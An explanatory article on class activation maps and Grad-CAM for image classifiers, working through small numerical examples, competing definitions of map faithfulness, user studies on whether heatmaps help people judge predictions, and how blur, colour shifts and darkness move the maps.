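# Saliency maps as a trust check for image classifiers: clean versus corrupted images

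## How a class activation map is made, and what "faithful" can mean

A saliency map is a heatmap over an image that is meant to show how much each region mattered to a model's output. Researchers make most of these maps for image classifiers, programs that give a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "fish", "church" or "pneumonia". A classifier gives a label and a confidence but no reasons, and the heatmap is supposed to supply them. Red over the fish, for example, suggests that the program detected the fish. Many people trust the prediction, or the whole model, because the red falls where they expected. Researchers developed this check mostly on clean photographs, but cameras also produce blurred, noisy, dark and heavily compressed ones. Whether the check also works on those images depends on how the maps are made and what counts as a good map.

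### From photograph to heatmap

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter responds wherever the image contains its pattern. One filter's responses form a grid called a feature map, with high numbers where the pattern is strong and zeros where it is absent. Each later layer runs its own filters over the previous layer's feature maps, so early layers detect edges and corners while late ones detect features such as scales or faces. The grid also gets coarser in later layers. In VGG-16, a widely used network from the 2010s, the last convolutional layer has a grid of only 14 by 14 cells. The layers after that turn the last feature maps into one number per label, called the class score. The network predicts the label with the highest score, and a formula called softmax converts the scores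 into probabilities.

The last feature maps are a convenient place to look for an explanation, because they still record where things are and yet lie close to the final score. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used this to define the class activation map (CAM). They rebuilt several networks so that only two simple steps separate the last feature maps from the class score S. The network adds up each feature map over all its cells, then takes a weighted sum of the totals:

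S = Σₖ wₖ · Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

Here Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of feature map k in row i and column j, and wₖ is the weight that training gave to that feature map for the class in question. The class activation map M contains the same products, but keeps the cells apart:

M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i, j)

The cells of M therefore sum exactly to S, and each cell is its location's share of the score. Enlarging M to the size of the photograph gives the heatmap. To use this method, Zhou and colleagues had to remove layers from the networks and retrain them, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points.

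Grad-CAM, the most used CAM method, avoids that cost. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, left the network as it was and took the weights from gradients. The gradient of the score at one cell of one feature map is the amount by which the class score would rise per unit of extra activation there. Averaging it over all Z cells of a feature map gives that map's weight αₖ, and the rest proceeds almost as before:

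αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j) )

ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only evidence for the class, and they argued that negative cells probably belong to other things in the picture. On a network of the kind that Zhou and colleagues built, the gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map, so its average equals wₖ up to a constant, and the two methods produce the same heatmap.

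### A hot spot that moves while the label stays

In a simple example, a network classifies a photograph of a man holding up a fish. Its last layer has two feature maps of four cells each, one responding to scales and the other to skin. The fish's body fills the top right of the photograph and its tail the bottom right, while the man's face is at the top left and his hands are at the bottom left. Training has given the "fish" class a weight of 2 on scales and 1 on skin, because anglers often pose with their catch. The network adds up each feature map before weighting it, so the gradient of the "fish" score is 2 in every cell of the scales map and 1 in every cell of the skin map. Averaging these gradients gives Grad-CAM the same weights as CAM, so the two methods agree.

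| Cell | Scales | Skin | Fish map, clean | Scales after blur | Fish map, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (face) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Top right (fish's body) | 4 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Bottom left (hands) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Bottom right (tail) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | 5 | 4 | 14 | 2 | 8 |

In the clean photograph, the top right gets 2 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 8 of the 14 points, so the heatmap is brightest over the body of the fish. Suppose the only other label is "dog", with a weight of −1 on scales and a weight of 2 on skin, since people hold dogs too. The score for "dog" is −5 + 8 = 3, so "fish" gets a probability above 99.99 percent.

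Blurring the photograph removes fine texture first. We can represent this by lowering the strongest scale activation from 4 to 1 and keeping everything else fixed, although real blur would change many activations at once. The score for "fish" drops to 8 and the score for "dog" rises to 6, so "fish" still wins, at 88 percent. But the hot spot has moved to the man's hands, whose value is still 3, because the fish's value fell. The heatmap doesn't show this because standard practice rescales every map so that its highest cell equals 1. The hands therefore go from 0.375 to 1, which changes their color from a pale tint to full red.

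A class activation map shows what contributes to one class's score, so the areas it highlights may not be the ones that decide which class wins. In this example, the hands are red in the map for "fish", but they add only 3 points to "fish" and 6 to "dog". Blanking out the hands increases the lead of "fish" from 2 points to 5, while blanking out the top right instead makes "dog" win by 7 to 6.

*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) documents the same pattern in a related type of model. A concept bottleneck model scores an image for named concepts, then adds up the weighted scores to get a label, so its explanation is a ranking of concepts rather than of places in the image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the mildest level of motion blur changed the top-ranked concept in 52 percent of images, while accuracy fell only from 94.8 to 92 percent. In a photograph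 of a cockatoo, stronger blur changed the order of the concepts, but the model still classified the image correctly.

### Other ways to set the weights

Several later methods build the map the same way but change the weights. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) replaced the plain average of the gradients with a weighted sum of the positive ones, so that a small dog would still show up on the map beside a large one. This weighting seems to make little difference. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) found the method very nearly the same as Grad-CAM with the negative gradients dropped.

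HiResCAM skips Grad-CAM's gradient averaging and multiplies each gradient by the activation in the same cell. This matters in networks that have a separate weight for each location. If a pattern appears equally strongly in two cells but only one has a nonzero weight, Grad-CAM highlights both equally, while HiResCAM highlights only the one that affects the class score. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proved that HiResCAM reflects the calculation of the class score in any network that ends in a single fully connected layer, when applied at the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM has no such guarantee in that setting.

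Ablation-CAM (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) computes its weights without gradients. It sets one feature map at a time to zero and uses the relative drop in the class score as that map's weight. For the clean fish photograph, the weights are 10/14 for scales and 4/14 for skin. The method is slow because the network has to run once for every feature map. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) reports that such gradient-free methods need hundreds or even thousands of runs per image.

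Unlike the other methods, Eigen-CAM uses no class information. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, used the first principal component of the feature maps as the heatmap. This is roughly the one pattern of activity that accounts for most of what the feature maps contain. An image therefore gets the same heatmap for "fish" as for "dog". In two examples, they altered photographs slightly so that VGG-16 changed its label. Grad-CAM's maps changed too, while Eigen-CAM's stayed almost identical. They count this as an advantage of their method, and for finding objects it may well be. It is a weakness for explaining the label, because a map that stays the same when the label changes cannot show why the label changed.

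### Corruptions and adversarial perturbations

The alterations in that test were adversarial perturbations, changes too small for a person to notice that an algorithm computes to make a particular classifier fail. Selvaraju and colleagues also tried Grad-CAM on such an image. VGG-16 was more than 99.99 percent sure that a photograph of a cat and a dog showed an airliner, but the Grad-CAM maps for the cat and the dog still highlighted the right animals. They called this robustness. However, the network had all but ruled out both of those labels, so the maps gave no sign that the label it returned was wrong.

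A corruption, such as blur, is a realistic degradation that can make an image hard to classify but wasn't designed to fool the classifier. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy over the degradations it is likely to meet, weighted roughly by how often they occur. It defines adversarial robustness as the classifier's accuracy under the worst change within a small size limit.

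Their test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption to photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for object recognition:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, stray coloured pixels from bit errors.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion of the camera, and zoom, when the camera moves quickly towards the object.
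- Weather: snow, frost on the lens, fog, and brightness, which varies with daylight.
- Digital: altered contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type comes at five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of every photograph. At the same level, fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for difficulty by dividing a network's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an older network. They also saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a "noisy" image is also slightly compressed.

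These types and levels are still in use. In *AR2*, Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025) used all 15 types and reported that the class activation maps of ordinarily trained networks shift or fragment on corrupted images. Most of the corruptions leave objects in place, so the map for a corrupted image can be compared cell by cell with the map for the clean one, though it is less clear what this comparison measures.

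### What makes a map good

The map for the blurred fish photograph had its hot spot on the man's hands. Researchers use the word "faithful" for two quite different standards, and whether this was a good map depends on which one is used.

Model faithfulness is the degree to which a map identifies the regions that influence the model's output on the given image. If the output is the score for "fish", the map of the blurred photograph is perfectly faithful, because it lists each cell's contribution to that score. Selvaraju and colleagues used the word in this sense. They tested it by covering patches of each photograph, recording how much the class score changed, and comparing the ranking of the patches with the heatmap. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for an older gradient method. Even 0.254 is far below 1, so either the maps or the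 patch test missed much of what the networks used.

Nobody can settle which by inspection. One can read off the contributions in a network with four cells, but in a real network researchers need an indirect measure, such as covering patches or the deletion and insertion scores, which track the model's confidence as regions are removed and restored. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on another kind of model, notes that such measures rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts. A map can also fail without blur. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, found positive scores on parts of an image that the network could not use.

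Clean-map agreement is the similarity between the map for a corrupted image and the map for its clean original. For the blurred fish, the Pearson correlation between the two maps is only 0.26, on a scale from −1 to 1. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022) use this correlation in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* and call it "CAM Faithfulness". They grant that the map for a blurred image represents what the network considers important in it, but object that it clashes with what people expect. One of their examples shows a man and a fish, with the heatmap on the man. The measure assumes, as they state, that the map for the clean image is correct. Even if it is, when a network really does rely on other evidence once the image is blurred, a map that conceals the change will score higher than one that shows it.

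Plausibility is how closely a map matches what people think is important in the image. Zhang and colleagues measured it by laying a five-by-five grid over the clear photograph, asking participants to tick the cells that mattered for the label, and correlating the ticks with the heatmap. An explanation has to make sense to people to be useful, but *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns that one that is plausible and unfaithful "may be the worst-case scenario" because it persuades people of something false about the model. That paper is about language software, but its definitions of faithfulness and plausibility also apply to images.

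One change to the fish photograph makes the three standards disagree completely. Suppose the photograph comes from an angling magazine that prints its name across the top left corner, and a third feature map responds to lettering, with a weight of 3 for "fish" and 0 for "dog". Classifiers do learn such shortcuts; Draelos and Carin mention one that recognised horses by a copyright watermark. In the clean photograph, the lettering has an activation of 4, which adds 12 points to the top left, so the hot spot is on the magazine's name. Blur makes the name illegible, so its activation falls to zero. Only the weak activation for scales and the activation for skin remain, and "fish" wins by 8 to 6 as before. People who look for the fish tick the two cells on the right.

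Here is how three possible heatmaps for that one blurred photograph would score. Each number is a Pearson correlation over the four cells.

| Heatmap for the blurred photograph | Model faithfulness (match with contributions to the "fish" score) | Clean-map agreement | Plausibility (match with people's ticks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, hottest on the hands | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.00 |
| Copy of the clean map, hottest on the lettering | −0.81 | 1.00 | −0.34 |
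| Map painted over the fish | 0.00 | −0.34 | 1.00 |

Each of these maps could come from a realistic method. Grad-CAM produces the map that highlights the hands. A network trained to reproduce Grad-CAM's clean-image maps would tend to highlight the lettering, reproducing the shortcut as well. A program trained on regions that people marked would highlight the fish regardless of what the classifier did.

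Ordinary test photographs rarely separate the standards this clearly. When the clean map already lies on the object, a map that resembles it will also look right to people, so clean-map agreement and plausibility rise and fall together. This is probably why people easily treat a drop in agreement as a fault in the explanation, when the classifier itself may have begun to rely on something else.

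## The argument for trusting a model whose map looks right

Medical researchers also decide whether to trust a classifier by checking whether its heatmap falls where they expect. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray reading, participants received a saliency map so they could judge whether the program had used the appropriate part of the image.

### Three premises

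Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, made an early and influential case for this practice. They introduced LIME, a method that grays out random combinations of patches in an image, records how the model's output changes, and highlights the patches that support the label most. People usually know something about the subject, they argued, so they can accept or reject a prediction once they understand the reasoning behind it. The argument rests on three premises, and each can fail in its own way:

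1. The map shows what the model used. This fails when the map is unfaithful, as when a class activation map highlights parts of an image that the network cannot use. It also fails when the evidence has no location. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that highlighting patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", since the tint is everywhere.
2. People know what the model should use. This fails when they cannot tell good evidence from bad, or when the bad evidence is something they would never think to look for, such as a slightly blurred background.
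3. A model that is right for the right reasons will keep being right. This fails when a model relies on the right region and still gets the label wrong, or when the evidence disappears. Scales are a good reason to label a photograph "fish", but blur removes them first.

The third premise has some support. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". It scored 94 percent on held-out posts from the same collection but only 57.3 percent on web pages from elsewhere, because it relied on features peculiar to that collection, such as message headers. A second version, with many of those features removed, scored 88.6 percent on the held-out posts and 69 percent on the web pages. Most people who saw explanations picked the second version, which did better on the web pages despite its lower test accuracy.

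Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a model from trusting one of its predictions. When Google's Inception network labelled a photograph of an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", LIME highlighted the fretboard. In their view, this explanation increases trust in the classifier even though the label is wrong, because the mistake is reasonable. That seems a fair judgement of the model, but someone who only wanted to know what kind of guitar it was would have taken the highlighted fretboard as confirmation of a wrong answer.

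### The first experiments

Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether maps help people recognise the better of two models. They compared VGG-16 with the less accurate AlexNet (mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20 on their photographs). They used only photographs that both networks had labelled correctly, so the labels could not show which network was better. Fifty-four online workers saw one map from each network and rated the networks' relative reliability. A score of 1 meant that VGG-16 seemed slightly more reliable, and 2 meant clearly more reliable. Negative scores favoured AlexNet.

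The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper map that multiplies the Grad-CAM heatmap by a pixel-level gradient map, and 1.00 with the pixel-level map alone. So the workers preferred the better network, but most of that preference was there without Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that the pixel-level maps look nearly identical whether they explain "cat" or "dog". The workers may therefore have been responding to how tidy the maps looked. The experiment also left out every photograph that either network got wrong, so it could not show whether a map helps anyone catch an error.

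When Selvaraju and colleagues examined VGG-16's errors, they found that "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations". This is useful to an engineer who wants to know why a network failed. But when a map makes a mistake look reasonable, the mistake is harder to spot for a user who is deciding whether to believe the label.

The best evidence for the check in "Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" is a classifier trained to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search. It was 82 percent accurate on new test images, but Grad-CAM maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. The maps led the researchers to a fault in the training pictures, where 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy rose to 90 percent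 on a more balanced test set.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They used 20 training photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the classifier, saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations, and answered again.

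| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, though the conditions were close to ideal. Snow is easy to see and point at, and nearly half the students had guessed the problem before they saw any explanation. The experiment also had no sound classifier for comparison, so the results could have been the same if the explanations had just made students suspicious of every classifier.

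### Four outcomes

Judging this check requires knowing how it performs on both correct and wrong predictions. An expected map leads to justified trust if the label is correct and false assurance if it is wrong. An odd map leads to justified doubt if the label is wrong and a false alarm if it is correct. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of AI advice on chest X-rays, similarly separates the advice from its explanation. Three radiologists rated the correctness of each independently, because either can be wrong while the other is right.

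In a hypothetical example, a classifier is 90 percent accurate on clean images, and its saliency map highlights the region people expect for 90 percent of its correct predictions and 30 percent of its wrong ones. On corrupted images, its accuracy is 60 percent, and the map highlights the expected region for 45 percent of correct predictions and 25 percent of wrong ones.

| Out of 1,000 images (invented numbers) | Clean | Corrupted |
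|---|---|---|
| Justified trust | 810 | 270 |
| False alarm | 90 | 330 |
| False assurance | 30 | 100 |
| Justified doubt | 70 | 300 |
| Probability that the label is correct if the map is as expected | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Probability that the label is correct if the map is odd | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The model correctly labels 810 of the 840 clean images with an expected map, which gives the 0.96, and 270 of the 370 such corrupted images, which gives the 0.73. False alarms, where a correct prediction has an odd map, rise from 10 percent of correct predictions on clean images to 55 percent on corrupted ones. Even on clean images, an odd map accompanies a correct label more often than a wrong one, because most labels are correct.

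Two things lower the probability from 0.96 to 0.73, and we can separate them by writing it as odds:

odds of a correct label, given an expected map = (correct ÷ wrong labels) × (match rate for correct ÷ match rate for wrong labels)

When the map looks right, the odds that the label is correct are 9 × 3 = 27 for clean images and 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 for corrupted ones. If accuracy fell to 60 percent but the maps stayed as informative as they were on clean images, the odds would be 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, a probability of 0.82. In this example, the classifier's lower accuracy reduces the probability more than the worse maps do. A user who learned on clean photographs that a good map means a 96 percent chance of a correct label will therefore be overconfident on corrupted ones, even if the maps are just as informative.

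On the clean images, rejecting every label with an odd map avoids 70 errors but also discards 90 correct labels, so the check is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong label is at least 1.3 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. On the corrupted images, it avoids 300 errors and discards 330 correct labels, which lowers the threshold to 1.1. The check can therefore still be useful on corrupted images, provided that nobody takes an expected map to mean that the label is almost certainly correct.

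### How people read the maps

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured what people believe about both right and wrong predictions. Its 19 small studies, each with 50 online participants, covered Grad-CAM and three other kinds of explanation. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to use the explanation instead of their own knowledge.

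| Grad-CAM maps | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| ImageNet objects | 70.8% | 55.2% |

These rates are much closer together than the invented ones. If a classifier is right 90 percent of the time, a map that convinced people would raise the probability that its label is correct from 0.90 to 0.91 for the bird images and to 0.92 for ImageNet.

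In another task, participants saw four heatmaps of the same photograph, each for a different candidate label, and tried to pick the one for the correct label. For bird photographs that the network had classified correctly, they succeeded 71.2 percent of the time. When the network was wrong, they succeeded 26.4 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

This may be an unfair test of the trust check, because people who don't know the label can't know where the map should fall. Kim and colleagues partly addressed this objection by repeating the ImageNet version of the four-heatmap task with the true label shown. Accuracy on correctly classified photographs fell slightly, from 51.2 to 49.2 percent. They suggest that people who know the label may favour heatmaps that fall neatly on the object, which isn't necessarily a good guide to the right answer. However, the participants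 were not bird experts, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are far from real-world use.

The participants still liked having explanations. They would give them up only for a model that was more accurate, by an average of 6.2 points for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones.

Experts don't seem to do much better. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, studied how radiologists read mammograms. Those who consulted the AI suggestion diagnosed correctly 78 percent of the time when it was correct and incorrectly 72 percent of the time when it was wrong. Many consulted the heatmap, often before the suggestion itself, but diagnostic error did not differ significantly between the experimental groups. The researchers had designed the heatmaps by hand, so the result is about how radiologists use such maps,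 not how good real ones are.

*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps. Some found benefits, but more found no effect. The maps also led people to agree with wrong predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies with clinicians, 37 of which used heatmaps or similar methods. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Two found that they did, and both used explanations designed to make clinicians reconsider.

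Ud Din and colleagues rated most of the 51 studies as having a high risk of bias, often because they involved fewer than ten clinicians. In one of the stronger studies, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were 82.5 percent accurate alone, 87.7 percent with an AI prediction and 88.5 percent with a saliency map as well. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and 31 percent of the changes the neurosurgeons made to their decisions because of the maps were for the worse. In another study, 45 physicians in an emergency department received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-rays and did not change their diagnoses.

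A possible reason is that many people never do the check. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites experiments in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without weighing its content.

### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

The husky experiment was about trust in a whole model, and a check could help with that even if it is a poor guide to single predictions. But the students had a strong hint, since one of the errors they saw was a husky in snow. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) covers the harder case in which the user doesn't know what the shortcut might be.

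Researchers trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding an artificial signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to every training image of one class. They counted a classifier as relying on the signal if adding it to images of other classes switched the prediction to the marked class more than 85 percent of the time. In the sound classifiers used for comparison, this happened less than 10 percent of the time.

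Four methods that compute pixel-level maps from gradients highlighted the tag whether or not the classifier relied on it. Adebayo and colleagues scored the maps by their similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for classifiers that relied on the tag and 0.76 for sound classifiers. Someone who saw a bright tag on such a map could not tell which kind of classifier had produced it. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and none of the four methods reliably revealed it. Grad-CAM was not among them, so its error rates could differ.

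Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned half of the participants about possible shortcuts. These are the median answers:

| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Classifier with shortcut, no warning | Classifier with shortcut, warning |
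|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (a pixel-level saliency map) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV (tests for concepts that the user names) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, the saliency maps did lower the median for the faulty classifier from 4 to 3, while the sound one stayed at 4. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, the typical participant became unsure about the faulty classifier but did not reject it. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may still reveal unknown shortcuts. But its score rates the explanation methods themselves, and people may not notice the differences it measures.

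### Whether good maps go with correct labels

Even a perfect reader can use a map to judge a prediction only if maps for right and wrong predictions differ, and on medical images they often don't. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) tested 16 heatmap methods and found that the plausibility of a map did not indicate whether the model's decision was right. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reached the same conclusion with two network architectures, three explanation methods and three sites in two countries. Once the model's confidence was taken into account, plausibility added at most a negligible amount of information about whether a prediction was right.

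In the simplest networks, the cells of a class activation map add up to the class score, so the map only shows where the evidence already counted in that score is located. It is not an independent check on the score. When such a network confidently predicts a disease that isn't there, the evidence behind its score is strong and lies in the chest, just as it does in a true case. The map can therefore represent that evidence faithfully and highlight plausible anatomy even though the diagnosis is wrong.

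Competing labels often share evidence, too. *CASE* (Williamson, Dwyer and Ji, 2025) compared the brightest 5 percent of pixels in the map for a network's top label with those in the map for its runner-up. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, it could show that the typical overlap was below half in only one of four networks. The maps may still be faithful, because the scores for two species of bird may both depend on the bird. But the heatmap will still be on the bird if the network picks the wrong species.

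One clear result supports the check. In *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence*, Thijssen, Dehghani and colleagues (2025) used four algorithms to classify colon polyps in 2,133 images as benign or premalignant. In all four, the diagnosis was more likely to be correct when more of the Grad-CAM heatmap lay on the polyp. Each additional percentage point multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.013 to 1.039, depending on the algorithm. At those rates, having all of the heatmap on the polyp instead of half would multiply the odds by about 1.9 in one algorithm and 6.8 in another. The association was weakest in the most accurate algorithm, which was right 79.3 percent of the time.

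A difference between the two tasks may explain the disagreement. A polyp is a small target in a picture full of irrelevant tissue, so a heatmap can miss it, whereas the evidence for the false findings in the chest X-rays was in plausible places. Badly framed polyps may also cause both stray heatmaps and wrong diagnoses.

This kind of link may not hold in a new setting. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* found that plausibility predicted correctness in the opposite direction at the new hospital from the one where the classifiers were trained, so a check tuned before deployment made errors harder to detect afterwards. A change in image quality might have a similar effect. Thijssen and colleagues suggest that doctors reposition the endoscope when the heatmap misses the polyp, but add that nobody yet knows whether blur or poor lighting also makes the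 heatmaps less accurate.

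## Blurred, tinted and darkened photographs: how far the maps move

Thijssen and colleagues left open whether blur and poor lighting make heatmaps of polyps less accurate. Zhang and colleagues had already measured how far such changes move a Grad-CAM map on everyday photographs. Their 2022 paper, *Debiased-CAM*, may be the first to frame the problem as a photograph that loses quality and keeps its correct label, but gets a heatmap that no longer falls where a user expects. The paper also proposes training a network to produce the same map for a degraded image as for the clean one, but the results from networks without that training are more informative about the trust check.

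### Five sets of corrupted pictures

| Study | Images | Task | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ImageNette: 13,395 photographs in ten classes | Name the object | Blur |
| 2 | NTCIR-12: 44,902 photographs from wearable cameras | Name one of 21 daily activities | Blur |
| 3 | COCO: 123,287 photographs with 616,435 captions | Write a caption | Blur |
| 4 | NTCIR-12 again | Name the activity | Colour temperature |
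| 5 | Transient Attributes: 4,584 outdoor photographs | Decide which of four labels apply, such as "snowy" | Day to night |

All five studies used Inception v3, a convolutional network already trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs to recognize 1,000 categories. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to each task and kept 20 to 33 percent of the images for testing. For the captioning task, they added a second network that writes a sentence word by word.

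The researchers scaled the photographs to at most 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and applied a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings, giving closer pixels more weight. The strength of the blur, σ, is the spread of that weighting in pixels, and they set it to 8, 16, 24 and 32. At σ = 32, about half the people in a pilot test could not recognise the pictures chosen for the later user studies.

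For the colour study, they started from 6,600 kelvin, the light of a cloudy day, and shifted it in steps of 1,800 down to 1,200 (deep orange) and up to 12,000 (blue). A camera with the wrong white balance makes the same kind of error. For nightfall, they took pairs of pictures of the same scene from the same camera position, one by day and one by night, and blended them pixel by pixel:

blend = (1 − ρ) × day + ρ × night

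Here ρ is 0 for full daylight and 1 for full night.

These set-ups differ in realism. Zhang and colleagues concede that blurring ImageNet photographs is artificial, since many may be stock pictures, whereas pictures from a wearable camera blur whenever the wearer moves, and some people blur them on purpose to protect bystanders. The day-to-night study has a different weakness, because two of its four labels, "sunny" and "dawn or dusk", describe the light itself. If a scene stops being sunny as it darkens, the evidence for "sunny" should disappear from the map, so the daytime map is the wrong comparison.

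### Correlation with the clean map

The researchers compared maps by their Pearson correlation, calculated over pixels. For a clean map A and a corrupted map B, with averages Ā and B̄, it is

r = Σ(Aᵢ − Ā)(Bᵢ − B̄) / √( Σ(Aᵢ − Ā)² · Σ(Bᵢ − B̄)² )

The imaginary photograph of a man with a fish has only four cells, so the whole calculation fits in a small table.

| Cell | Clean map minus its average of 3.5 | Blurred map minus its average of 2 | Product |
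|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (face) | −2.5 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Top right (fish's body) | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left (hands) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Bottom right (tail) | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 2. The squares in the two middle columns add up to 29 and 2, so r = 2 / √58 = 0.26.

Zhang and colleagues chose this measure because it comes close to how people judge the similarity of heatmaps. They also tried one based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which treats each map as a probability distribution, and got much the same results.

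The correlation doesn't measure changes in overall strength. If blur halved every value in the clean map, r would still be 1, even though half the evidence for "fish" had gone. It also doesn't measure how far a hot spot moves. If the only hot spot in a strip of four cells is in the second cell, moving it to either the third or the fourth gives r = −0.33. Enlarging a coarse map to the size of the photograph smooths it and reduces this effect, but a small shift can still lower the correlation a lot.

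Despite its name, "CAM Faithfulness" also gives the ordinary network a perfect score of 1 on every clean photograph, whatever the map highlights, because it compares that map with itself.

### What happened to the ordinary network

One of the test photographs shows a man with a fish. The ordinary network labelled the sharp version "fish" with full confidence. At a blur of σ = 8, Zhang and colleagues measured a confidence of 98.8 percent and a correlation of 0.814 with the clean map. At σ = 16, "fish" was still the top label, but confidence fell to 39 percent and the correlation to −0.314. A negative correlation means that the blurred map tends to be bright where the clean map was dark, and the map at σ = 16 was bright over the man. At σ = 32, the network predicted "dog".

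The averages over whole test sets also fell as the blur increased. The researchers measured task performance as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when a classifier finds every image of a class without including any others. They plot the averages as curves instead of printing them. However, they do print how far the network with the special training beat the ordinary one, and this puts a ceiling on the ordinary network's results, because neither measure can exceed 1. On the most blurred activity pictures, the specially trained network's task performance was 302 percent higher, so the ordinary network's can have been at most 1 / 4.02, or about 0.25. The same reasoning gives a ceiling for each level of blur:

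| Blur (σ) | Objects: task performance | Objects: clean-map agreement | Activities: task performance | Activities: clean-map agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 24 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

These are upper limits, and the real values could be much lower. The network started with a perfect score on sharp pictures of objects because ImageNette is a subset of the ImageNet photographs it was trained on. The activity pictures are the better guide to ordinary use, and both measures fell much further on them.

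Tinting did less damage than blur. At the deepest orange, task performance was at most 0.91 and agreement at most 0.86. Blue tints moved the maps less than orange ones did, probably because the orange shifts changed the pixel values more. Performance and agreement both declined as the outdoor scenes darkened, but the paper shows the averages for that study only as curves.

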